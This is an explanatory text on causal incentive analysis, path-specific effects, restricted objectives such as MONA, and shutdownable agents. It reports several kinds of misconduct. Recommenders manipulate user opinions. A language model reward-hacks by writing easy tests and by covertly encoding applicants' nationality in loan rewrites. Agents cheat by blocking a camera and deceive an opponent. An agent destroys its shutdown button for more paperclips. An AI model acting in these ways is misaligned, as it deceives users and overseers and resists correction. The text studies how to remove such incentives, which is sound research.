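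A reader's comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, gives an example we can calculate. The system presents five links in sequence, and the user leaves at the first one they do not click. A user clicks a link about cats with probability 50%. They click the first link about pandas with probability only 40%, but anyone who clicks it becomes so fond of pandas that they click all the later panda links.

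- Five cat links give 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97 expected clicks.
- Five panda links give 0.4 × 5 = 2 expected clicks.
- Five panda links would give 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66 expected clicks if the user's opinion of pandas did not change.

A system rewarded for clicks shows pandas. If it still showed pandas but the user's opinion stayed what it would have been had the system shown cats, expected clicks would fall from 2 to 0.66. The system therefore has an incentive to influence the user's opinion, and the change of opinion is a means of getting clicks.

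Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts. In the example, the system compares 0.97 with 0.66 and shows cats. The posts still influence the user's opinions, but the opinions no longer influence the reward, so the system has no incentive to change them. As Everitt and colleagues point out, it still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, so it continues to look for posts that the user wants.

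The click prediction must not include the effect of changed opinions. A model trained on long browsing sessions could learn that users click many panda links in a row, which would bring the incentive back. Carey and colleagues suggest a model that treats posts as independent, or one trained on a single post per user. The reader who described the pandas replies that posts are not independent in practice and that using one post per user would leave much less data.

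Even with a perfect prediction, the system will change people's opinions if every available post changes them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reports a simulation in which removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. Simulated users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and a system that predicted their interests accurately kept showing them the same topics.

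A system may have an incentive but not act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes incentives that are present from those that a learning system pursues. For example, a recommender system might gain by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, but never learn which recommendations would drive them away.

### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

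Armstrong and Gorman argue that the redesign can fail to remove manipulation. In their example, a game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys one. To prevent this, the designers reward the matching system for the purchases it predicts from the player's original ranking of the weapons.

This works if the opponent's weapon affects only the ranking. Suppose, however, that the choice is between a cheap sword and an expensive mace that is no better. Players who face a mace come to overrate it, but they also learn how to fight with one. Say that the sword costs $5 and the mace $20. The system then sees two kinds of player:

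- After facing a sword, players keep their original ranking, learn sword skills and spend $5.
- After facing a mace, players overrate the mace, learn mace skills and spend $20.

To calculate its reward for choosing the mace, the system has to predict what players with the original ranking but mace skills would spend. It never observes such players, and two explanations of the extra spending fit its data perfectly. If it attributes the extra spending to the ranking, it predicts $5 and gains nothing by choosing the mace. If it attributes the spending to mace skills, it predicts $20 and promotes the mace as before.

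A few unusual players may provide the missing combination, such as an artist who never noticed which weapon was stronger and bought the mace for its looks. Armstrong and Gorman doubt that this would help, because the system would then base its treatment of everyone on the artist's behavior.

Replying to the post, the researchers who proposed the redesign agree that an agent without a control incentive on X may still influence X as a side effect, especially when X and the utility are statistically dependent. They say the definition covers only the agent's instrumental goals, and they renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong and Gorman answer that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the system can learn to behave as though it were deliberately manipulating X.

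The reply is right about the definition. If the reward were what a player with the original ranking would spend, the system would have no incentive to influence the ranking, however much it changed the ranking by accident. But in the mace example, the system may be maximizing a wrong estimate of that reward, one that mistakes the effect of the ranking for an effect of skill. Even though the graph has no arrow from the new ranking to the intended reward, the reward the system has learned to predict may still depend on the new ranking.

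### Proxies and impact incentives

In the paper that proposed the redesign, Carey and colleagues had already warned that the absence of an incentive on a variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. Otherwise an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same decisions as an incentive on the variable itself. In the game, skill with the mace is a proxy for overrating it. Even with a correct prediction, a system rewarded for teaching mace skills would match players with mace-wielding opponents and change their rankings as well. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a full formal understanding of proxies as an open problem.

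Carey's 2024 thesis adds the concept of an impact incentive, which describes an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence helps the agent gain utility or is only a side effect. The concept is meant to capture the changes in opinion that remain after the redesign. Rewarding predicted clicks removes the arrow from the user's new opinions to the reward but leaves the arrow from the posts to those opinions.

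## Effects along chosen paths and through later decisions

The nested potential response U_{X_d} sets X to the value that results from all routes from the decision to X, and this value then affects utility through every route from X to U. Some questions require separating these routes. In the variant of the lecture example with notes, restoring the old attendance when the lectures are online raises the average score by 10 points, of which 7.5 come from the notes and 2.5 from being in the room.

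A decision can also affect X along more than one path. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, discuss a trial in which researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops on finding work and gave 552 others a booklet of tips. The workshops may improve mental health by helping people find jobs. They may also make people more confident, which helps them find jobs and can improve their mental health in other ways. The natural indirect effect through employment includes the effect on mental health of jobs people find because they are more confident. To exclude this part, a researcher needs a path-specific effect, which is the effect of a decision along only the chosen causal paths.

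### Substituting values arrow by arrow

To isolate a path, we cannot hold the variables on it fixed, because they have to change for the path to carry anything. Pearl instead decides for each arrow whether it passes on the change. For given background factors ε and a move from an old decision d to a new decision d', the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute every variable under d. These are the baseline values.
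2. Mark the arrows on the chosen paths as active and all others as inactive.
3. Set D to d' and recompute the other variables, from causes to effects. In each equation, use the new value of a cause if its arrow is active and the baseline value if it is not.
4. Subtract the baseline utility U_d(ε) from the new utility.

If every arrow is active, the result is the total effect. If only the arrow from D to U is active, the result is the natural direct effect, with all other variables counted as intermediate.

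Pearl's own example has two intermediate variables, W and X, and W also affects X:

W = f_W(D, ε_W)

X = f_X(D, W, ε_X)

U = f_U(W, X, ε_U)

For the effect along D → W → X → U, the arrows from D to X and from W to U are inactive. The equations become

W = f_W(d', ε_W)

X = f_X(d, W, ε_X)

U = f_U(W_d(ε), X, ε_U).

Substituting each equation into the next gives the path-specific effect:

f_U(W_d(ε), f_X(d, f_W(d', ε_W), ε_X), ε_U) − U_d(ε).

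An ordinary intervention fixes the output of an equation, whereas here we keep the equations and choose their inputs. Pearl suggests that choosing inputs is the more fundamental operation, because many practical questions are about redirecting influence rather than fixing values.

### Four paths in a linear model

With numbers, and without background factors, suppose that

W = 3D

X = 2D + W

U = D + 4X + 5W.

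Unlike Pearl's example, this model has a direct arrow from D to U. Changing D from 0 to 1 raises W to 3, X to 5 and U to 36. The part of U's increase that passes through X is 4 × 5 = 20 points, and the remaining 16 points do not involve X. Each part combines two paths.

| Path | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| D → U | 1 | 1 |
| D → W → U | 3 × 5 | 15 |
| D → X → U | 2 × 4 | 8 |
| D → W → X → U | 3 × 1 × 4 | 12 |
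| Total | | 36 |

For the last path, the procedure gives W = 3, then X = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3, and U = 0 + 4 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 12. W is 3 in the equation for X but 0 in the equation for U. Using 3 in both would give 27, because it would include the 15 points that W contributes directly to U. Researchers call a variable that must take two different values in this way a recanting witness, and it generally prevents them from computing the effect from data.

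The 20 points through X already involve the same conflict. Calculating X_1 requires W = 3, its value under D = 1, but calculating U_{0,X_1} also requires W = 0, its value under D = 0. The path D → X → U avoids this conflict because W stays at 0 throughout. In the workshop trial, this path corresponds to the effect through employment but not through confidence.

*G-Computation to Causal Mediation Analysis With Sequential Multiple Mediators*, a study of how hepatitis C leads to liver cancer, uses an expression with a separate index for each path. *G-Computation to Causal Mediation Analysis With Sequential Multiple Mediators* has two intermediate variables in sequence, so in the notation used here the expression is

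U_{d₁, W_{d₂}, X_{d₃, W_{d₄}}}.

In the linear model, the nested potential response equals d₁ + 15d₂ + 8d₃ + 12d₄. Changing one index from 0 to 1 switches on one path and adds the same amount whichever other paths are already on. If the variables interact, a path's contribution depends on the order in which the paths are switched on. It can take up to eight values, since each of the other three paths may be on or off.

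The number of paths also grows quickly with the number of intermediate variables. If ten intermediate variables come in sequence and each affects all later ones, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths from D to U, and few of them are likely to be of interest individually.

A choice of paths can express a moral or legal judgment, and *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* includes path-specific effects among its measures for this reason. Suppose we add a period of part-time work, W, to the earlier hiring example, in which D is sex, X is qualifications and U is hiring. Part-time work may leave an applicant less qualified, and the employer may also hold it against the applicant directly. Someone who accepts selection by qualifications but objects to sex affecting hiring in any other way would activate only the arrows D → U, D → W and W → U. Designers can similarly exclude paths from an AI system's objective,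 so that the system gains nothing from effects along them.

### When the intermediate variable is a decision

In the lecture example, X is already a decision, since students choose whether to attend. The attendance equation describes their policies, and X_0 is what they would choose under those policies if the lectures were not online.

This is the right value if the lecturer records in secret. But suppose the students find out that recordings will follow, and those who attend only if the lectures are not online stay at home. Attendance is then 30% instead of 80%, and the average score is 66 instead of 76. The "natural" value of X therefore depends on whether we hold the students' policies fixed or let them choose again.

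*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) builds this distinction into causal models with several agents. It adds a variable for the rule behind each decision, with arrows from whatever the agent takes into account when choosing the rule. A *post-policy* intervention changes a decision after all agents have settled on their rules, so the other agents keep those rules. A *pre-policy* intervention changes a rule or some other feature of the game in advance, and the other agents know about the change when they choose their own rules.

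In the main example, a worker decides whether to go to university and a firm then decides whether to hire the worker. Half of the workers are hard-working and half are lazy, but the firm sees only whether a worker has a degree. A job raises a worker's utility by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard-working worker and by 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from rejecting a hard-working one.

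In one equilibrium, no worker goes to university and the firm hires everyone without a degree. Neither side could gain by changing its own policy. Since no graduates apply, the firm loses nothing by having a rule to reject them. If someone forces a worker to go to university and the firm keeps its rule, the worker loses an average of 1.5 and gets no job. But if the firm knows in advance that every worker has to go, it will hire them all, because it gains 0.5 on average by hiring and loses 0.5 by rejecting. The worker's expected utility is then 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

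Let D = 1 if the worker goes to university and X = 1 if the firm hires the worker. In this equilibrium D = 0 and U = 5. The nested potential response U_{X_1} is the utility of a worker who doesn't go to university but whom the firm treats as it would treat a graduate. It is 0 if the firm keeps its rule and 5 if the firm chooses again knowing that every worker must go to university. By the definition used for single agents, the worker has an instrumental control incentive on hiring only if the firm's rule stays fixed.

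If agents can choose again, X_d may not have a single value. The job market has other equilibria, including one in which everyone goes to university and one in which half of the hard workers do. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer a question with a set of values, one for each equilibrium, or ask whether a statement holds in all of them. Holding the rules fixed doesn't remove the ambiguity if we don't know which equilibrium the agents are in. For example, a worker forced to go to university gets 3.5 if the firm's rule is to hire graduates and −1.5 if its rule is to reject them.

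The same difficulty can arise when a single agent decides twice. Suppose the lecturer can later hold a revision class, which has a disutility of one point. The class adds two points to the average if the lectures were offline and nothing if they were online. The best plan is still to go online and not hold the class, which gives 66 points. Staying offline and holding the class would give 64 + 2 − 1 = 65.

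Let X be the revision class. An optimal policy may include any rule for what to do after staying offline, since the lecturer never stays offline. If the rule is to hold no class, U_{X_0} = 66 and there is no incentive on the class. If we let the lecturer choose again, the lecturer would hold the class and U_{X_0} would be 65, since the class lowers utility by a point and adds nothing to the recordings. The two readings give the same value if the policy specifies the best later decision in every situation, including those that never occur.

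A model of a law or regulation should usually let the other agents choose again, because they know about the change. Hammond and colleagues model a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. Before the ban, the model's two insurers charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244. About 28% of customers never switch, and the others face a switching cost of £38.

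After the ban, one insurer charges everyone £288 and the other charges £250, because both earn more from customers who stay than they would by competing for new ones. The average customer's gain from having insurance falls from £52 to about £23, although the regulator expected customers to benefit. If the regulator also removed the cost of switching, both insurers would charge £224 and the gain would rise to £72. The model is too simple to forecast real prices, but it shows why an analyst can't hold fixed the insurers' old pricing rules, which the ban makes illegal.

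### Effects that pass through another agent

Often the question is about a past event, and the agents' policies are then part of what happened. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) considers an AI system that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the treatment failed, but would have succeeded if the system had made a different first recommendation. The other treatment might have been better for the patient, or recommending it might have led the clinician to step in.

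If there is only one recommendation, U_{X_d} separates these explanations by keeping the actual recommendation but setting the clinician's response to what it would have been under the alternative d. But sepsis treatment takes many rounds, in which the system and the clinician respond to each other and to the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that ordinary path-specific effects can be misleading in this setting.

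Suppose we hold the system's later recommendations at their actual values and block the first recommendation's effect on the patient's condition. The effect through the clinician is then always zero for a clinician who looks only at the patient and ignores the system, even though a different treatment could have changed the patient's condition and so the clinician's later decisions. If we unblock the first recommendation's effect on the patient, the effect through the clinician can be positive for a clinician who never overrides anything, because it includes the benefit of the treatment.

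The agent-specific effect uses three runs of the same case, with the same background factors:

- In the alternative run, the system makes the alternative recommendation and both agents respond as they naturally would.
- In the actual run, the system makes its actual recommendation and everything happens as it did.
- In the mixed run, the system makes its actual recommendation, the clinician's decisions come from the alternative run and the system's later recommendations come from the actual run.

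The clinician-specific effect is the outcome of the mixed run minus the outcome of the actual run. The same definition applies to any agent or group of agents.

Pearl's procedure cannot produce the mixed run because the patient's condition needs three values: one in the actual run, one in the alternative run, and one when the actual treatment is combined with the clinician's response to the alternative. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore generalize path-specific effects so that an arrow can carry a value from the actual run, the alternative run or the modified model itself.

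They tested the measure on a sepsis simulator, where success meant that the patient survived 20 rounds or left hospital earlier. A trust parameter set how often the simulated clinician accepted the system's recommendations. From runs in which the patient died, they selected 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points.

On average, the clinician-specific effect of the system's actions fell as trust rose. It reached zero when the clinician accepted everything, although the path-specific measure remained positive. With trust at 0.6, the clinician-specific effect exceeded 0.75 for almost 40% of the selected system actions. Much of the apparent effect of a better recommendation therefore came from the clinician's response to it. The clinician was a program that overrode the system at random with a set probability, so the experiment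 confirms that the measure gives sensible results but provides little evidence about real doctors.

The results also depend on how chance carries over from one run to another. The paper assumes *noise monotonicity*, which means that each variable's values can be ordered so that a higher background factor never leads to a lower value. In a second test environment, six simulated agents had to spread out evenly over a network. The researchers knew the true model there, and their estimates for 854 alternative actions became much less accurate when they assumed a wrong order. They did not know the true model for the sepsis simulator, where five other orders gave similar results.

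Instead of noise monotonicity, Hammond and colleagues assume that an agent who randomizes does so separately for each situation it might face. For example, a clinician might accept or override with equal probability, whatever the system recommends, and always override with the same standard treatment. Under noise monotonicity, this clinician would have made the same decisions after any other recommendation, so the clinician-specific effect is zero. If the clinician instead randomizes separately for each recommendation, a different one would have changed the decision half the time, and the effect could be large. The clinician's record fits both assumptions equally well.

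### Dividing an effect among agents

The part of an effect that passes through other agents and the rest of the effect do not in general sum to the total, for the same reason that natural direct and indirect effects do not. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) solves this as Pearl did, by reversing one of the changes. The *total agent-specific effect* measures the change when the original action is kept but all agents take the later actions they would have taken after the alternative. The *reverse state-specific effect* measures the change from switching the alternative action back to the original while keeping those later actions. The total effect is the total agent-specific effect minus the reverse state-specific effect. If X stands for all later actions together, this is Pearl's identity, with the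 total agent-specific effect as the natural indirect effect and the reverse state-specific effect as the reverse direct effect.

In one simulated case, the clinician followed the system's recommendation of mechanical ventilation in round 10, and the treatment failed. Vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, would have given an 82% chance of success. Of this 0.82 effect, 0.374 passes through the later actions of the clinician and the system, and the remaining 0.446 through changes in the patient's condition.

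The paper uses the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, to divide the 0.374 between the two agents. The method adds the agents to the calculation one at a time, records how much each one changes the result, and averages these changes over all possible orders. We can apply it to the paths in the lecture example too. The direct effect of going online is 12 if we count it first and 17 if we count it last, so its Shapley value is 14.5. The indirect effect is −15 if we count it first and −10 if we count it last, so its Shapley value is −12.5. The two values add up to the total effect of 2 because the method splits the five points of interaction equally between them.

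The split matters in practice because, across 8,728 alternative actions in the sepsis simulator, the separate effects through the clinician and the system differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley values always add up, but they divide the interaction equally by convention, and nothing about the patient or the agents makes that division correct.

A more troubling result comes from a second experiment, in which a language model, the planner, told two simulated robots which objects to fetch and where to take them. The researchers forced one robot to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. Yet the planner received a Shapley value of zero, and the robot received the whole agent-specific effect. Because the calculation sets the robot's movements directly, changing the planner's instruction makes no difference,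 whether or not the robot's movements are changed too. An agent that acts only by giving orders will therefore never receive credit or blame on this measure.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also divide the state-specific part among the patient's successive conditions. Each condition's share depends on how much better we could estimate the effect if we knew the chance events at that point. In the ventilation case, almost all of the state-specific part goes to the patient's condition in round 13. The estimate is most uncertain there, but most of the influence does not necessarily pass through that condition. If nothing in the environment or the policies is random, the method cannot divide the effect.

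They suggest using the decomposition to assign blame. A clinician should foresee how a treatment will affect the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system will respond. In the ventilation case, leaving out the system's share would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame. Hammond and colleagues point toward a stricter view for agents who can anticipate one another. On this view, if one agent's choice of policy leaves another with only one rational response, and that response causes harm, the first agent may be partly to blame.

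Developers face similar questions when teams of language models fail at a task. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes agent-specific effects as part of the theoretical foundation for tracing failures. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses a simpler method for single agents, which changes one step in the record of a failed run, reruns the same agent from there many times and compares how often it fails. In an artificial model where two steps interacted to cause the failure, Shapley values based on these reruns were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third.

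The agent's policy stays fixed in the reruns, but all later steps respond to the change, so each comparison measures a total effect. To find how much of that effect passes through one later step, a developer would have to change only that step, setting it to what it would have been after the earlier change, as in the mixed run of the sepsis case.

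## Choosing while leaving out the effects through one variable

An ordinary agent ranks its options by expected utility, which includes effects along every causal path from the decision to utility. Designers sometimes want an agent that pursues its goal but gains nothing by influencing one variable X, such as a user's opinions or the agent's own off switch. They can have the agent rank each option d by E[U_{d,X_{d'}}], the average utility if it chose d but X took the value it would have under a default decision d'. Since d' is the same for every option, no option can score higher by changing X.

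### The agent's own policy as the default

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, worked out an early rule of this kind from an idea of Chris Olah's. The default is whatever the agent itself is going to do. If the agent follows policy π and considers switching to π', the alternative has the value

v_π(π') = Σ_x P(X_π = x) E[U_{π',x}],

where X_π is the value of X under π, and U_{π',x} is the utility under π' with X set to x. A policy π is optimal if no π' has a higher value than π itself. Finding an optimal policy is therefore like finding an equilibrium in a game, because the policy has to be a best response to itself.

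Taylor's example is a machine with a shutdown button. The designers want the machine to make paperclips while the button is unpressed, shut down once someone presses it, and not interfere with the button. The machine has four possible actions.

| Action | State of the button | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | not pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 5 | 0 |
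| Make 10 paperclips, which leads to a press | pressed | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | not pressed | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary agent would destroy the button and get 9. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is optimal. If the agent shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and with an unpressed button it would have done better to make 10 paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, the button ends up pressed, and with a pressed button it would have done better to shut down. The only optimal policy chooses each of these two actions with a probability of 50%. Both then have a value of 5, compared with 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it.

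The agent now leaves the button alone, as the designers wanted. But its actual utility is always 0, since it shuts down only when the button is unpressed and makes paperclips only when making them leads to a press. The value of 5 comes from treating the button's state as independent of the action.

Similar losses occur in a ten-step version, where the human presses the button after the eighth paperclip and the agent can see whether it has been pressed. A reader of Taylor's post calculated that the agent should aim for ten paperclips with probability 5/9 and otherwise shut down immediately. Under the rule, this policy has a value of about 5.6, but it actually yields about 1.1, whereas destroying the button first would yield 9.

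Another comment on the post describes a case where Taylor's rule ignores useful information. Suppose the agent sees a coin toss, and someone will press the button on heads but not on tails. A paperclip is worth 3 points if the button is pressed, and a staple is worth 2 points if it is not. The agent can't affect the button, so the sensible policy is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, for an average of 2.5. Under Taylor's rule, the agent makes paperclips every time, for an average of 1.5. The formula draws the state of the button independently of the coin the agent saw, so the coin seems to carry no information.

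A nested potential response avoids this mistake because the background factors, including the coin, stay the same when we compute X. The agent would use the coin but would still have no reason to interfere with the button.

### A default chosen by the designer

A reply to Taylor's post, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggests making X artificially independent of the action by giving X its own probability distribution. The agent's policy then no longer has to be a best response to itself, but someone has to choose the distribution.

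In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt derive the intermediate variable's value from a default decision that the designer picks. They intend the method for "delicate" variables, which are easy to harm through deliberate influence and hard to write a reward for. A user's political beliefs are an example, since it may be wrong for a company to decide which beliefs its system should encourage. Another is the program that computes an agent's reward, because a penalty for tampering with it would not work if the tampering removed the penalty.

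Their path-specific objective is the effect of a decision along all paths that avoid the delicate variable X. For a default decision d', the agent chooses the d that maximizes

E[U_{d,X_{d'}}] − E[U_{d'}].

This is the natural direct effect of moving from d' to d. The second term is the same for every option, so only the nested term affects the choice.

An agent that maximizes the path-specific objective acts optimally for a modified model in which the equation for X is replaced with X = X_{d'}(ε), so this modified model determines its incentives. The new equation does not contain D, so no chain of arrows leads from D to X. As shown earlier, this rules out an instrumental control incentive on X. The agent's decisions can still change X in the real environment.

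If the agent acts repeatedly, its first action can also change other parts of the environment that later affect X. The designer must therefore compute every future value of X under the default and assume a policy for the agent's later decisions. If the computed values depended on anything the present decision influences, the agent would again have an incentive to influence X.

### How the default changes the rule

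Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe three ways to set X. The most principled is a *policy baseline*, which simulates how X would develop if the agent followed a policy the designer trusts. A designer who can't simulate this can use a *state baseline*, which is a rule for how X tends to develop on its own. The simplest choice is a *fixed state*, which keeps X at its recorded present value and works best when X would change little. The recommendation system in an earlier section uses a fixed state, because it is rewarded for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions.

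In the lecture example, the choice affects how much the lecturer seems to gain by going online. The state baseline below assumes that 60% of students attend, whatever their type, and the fixed state assumes that everyone came to the most recent lecture.

| What determines attendance in the calculation | Not online | Online | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual decision (ordinary expected utility) | 64 | 66 | 2 |
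| Policy baseline: never online | 64 | 76 | 12 |
| Policy baseline: always online | 49 | 66 | 17 |
| State baseline: 60% attend | 58 | 72 | 14 |
| Fixed state: everyone attends | 70 | 80 | 10 |

If making the recordings took effort worth 15 points, the lecturer would make them only under the "always online" baseline. All four restricted rules remove the incentive on attendance, so the designer cannot use that requirement to choose among them.

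### The ice-cream example

An agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If it takes the long way, the ice cream melts before it arrives, and the reward is 1. The short way would give a reward of 10, but someone is blocking the path beside a river. The agent can clear the path by pushing the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself.

An ordinary agent pushes the person aside, takes the short way and gets 10. Let X be the person's position, and suppose the agent instead calculates utility with X held at a fixed state. In its calculation, the person is still on the path after the push, so pushing and then taking the short way earns 0. The long way earns 1, so the agent takes it.

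The restricted agent still responds to changes in X. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, that becomes the recorded state, and the agent takes the short way for a reward of 10. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested an agent that had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the clear path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

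A corrected reward subtracts 11 for pushing the person. Under this reward, the ordinary agent gets −1, the restricted agent gets 1, and the restricted agent with random actions averages 0.9. The last agent averaged 1.43 before the correction, which implies that it pushed the person in about one run in twenty. Its objective leaves out harm to the person as well as the benefit of a clear path, so the agent has no reason to avoid such accidents.

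In this example, a designer could simply penalize pushing. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

### Preference drift and the assumption of stability

The same 2022 paper contains the recommendation simulation mentioned earlier, in which users become more interested in whatever they see and more likely to return after clicking on an article. It had 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and was run with 100 random seeds. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful systems replaced the least successful ones. This selection favored systems that made their users more predictable.

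The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the systems to build loyalty through good recommendations. They selected among the restricted systems by how many clicks each would have received if preferences had developed according to the default. All three kinds of default reduced preference drift and left accuracy about the same, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

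An older remedy, which moves systems between groups of users so that they don't benefit from their own influence, at first seemed to work better because it slowed learning, and the less accurate systems changed preferences less. Later it made the systems more accurate than the others, and preferences then drifted further.

Even random recommendations caused some drift, so removing an incentive is enough for safety only if X is what the paper calls *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at X are unlikely to harm it. The paper compares a variable that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

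One harmful case shows that a variable is unstable, but proving that a variable is stable is hard. Some behavior will harm any manipulable variable, so stability can only mean that the behavior we expect from the agent won't harm it. The authors find this plausible for a well-isolated reward program, and perhaps for political beliefs, which already withstand influence from many directions. But they note that the content a user finds most interesting might happen to radicalize the user. A system with no incentive to change beliefs would then still change them systematically, a possibility that Armstrong and Gorman had raised.

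Attendance in the lecture example is unstable too. Suppose recordings add 15 points for an absent student instead of 20, and only 5 for one who attends. The average score is then 64 offline and 61 online, so an ordinary lecturer stays offline. With "never online" as the policy baseline, the restricted lecturer calculates an average of 71 for going online and therefore does so. Attendance falls from 80% to 30%, and the average score drops from 64 to 61. The ordinary lecturer protects attendance because it affects scores. The restriction removes that reason to protect attendance, as well as any reason to manipulate it.

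### Leaving out everything after the next step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to everything that happens after an agent's next step. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that lead to high total reward, including reward many steps later. With MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in the future.

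Later states and rewards no longer count toward the objective, so no chain of arrows leads through them to the agent's utility. Farquhar and colleagues use this to prove that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards. It still has one on the present state, the immediate reward and the approval score, so it could gain by misleading the overseer about a single action. The overseer's judgment replaces the omitted rewards, so the method does not require estimating what later states would have been under a default decision.

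In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality perfectly predict the rewarded decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities and to use the tone when deciding. With MONA, it didn't learn to do this.

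The agent again learned to pass on the nationality when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They let a frozen model complete each loan decision and used its success as the approval score.

MONA doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within one step, for example by writing a program that only contains the expected test answers. It also excludes good plans whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a system trained this way would have found "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players at first took for a blunder. In 2025 they proposed the method for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

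The method's performance also depends on the quality of the approval score. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied one of the original test environments, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original data, agents with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases, while MONA agents with perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced perfect approval with a learned model, the best agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so too little training could explain its poor performance.

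### What the agent gives up

A restricted agent can at best match an unrestricted one in expected utility. The ice-cream agent gives up 9 of 10 points. The loss is small when the agent gains most of its utility through other paths, and total when the protected variable is the only path.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested both situations in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. In their first game, an agent is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It can defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees this choice wants to attack only if the agent is weak. The agent gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Its best policy is to always defend, which deceives the opponent when the agent is weak and yields 2.9 points on average. A path-specific objective that leaves out the effect on the opponent's decision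 makes the agent choose honestly. If the opponent attacks whenever the agent retreats, the honest policy yields 2.8 points on average, 0.1 less than always defending.

In the second game, the agent knows a number that the other player has to guess, and it scores only by influencing the guess. Removing that influence leaves the agent nothing to learn, so it doesn't even report the number truthfully. Sahbane and colleagues had more success with *shielding*, which checks each new policy and rejects it if it deceives. Shielding allowed honest communication, but their version had to check every possible state of a very small game.

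Recent proposals for shutdownable agents apply a similar restriction to the length of an agent's life. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lifespans, so it acts as though it could not affect when it will be shut down. Thornley argues that such an agent would accept shutdown and still be useful.

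Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares agents trained along these lines to someone who argues against paying taxes. The person reasons that they will either go to jail or not, and that they would be better off with the money in both cases, so there seems to be no reason to pay. This argument treats going to jail as fixed, although not paying makes it more likely. In a game Thorstad describes, an agent lives for two steps but can press a button to live for three more. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins. The restricted agent chooses each lifespan half the time, however many coins a longer life would bring, so its loss has no upper limit.

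Thorstad's comparison is a good argument against using the rule to pursue one's own interests. Taxpayers want to stay out of jail, so they should consider how their decisions affect their chance of going there. The designers of a restricted agent, however, use the rule because they don't want the agent to act on its influence over shutdown, even when that would earn more coins. Thorstad accepts that safety can be worth a loss of performance, but asks for better evidence about how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

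### Axioms for counterfactual utility

An agent that gives up utility may still choose consistently. Economists usually judge consistency by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for preferences between lotteries. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must be transitive. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery must not change which one it prefers, and sufficiently small changes in probability must not reverse a strict preference. An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

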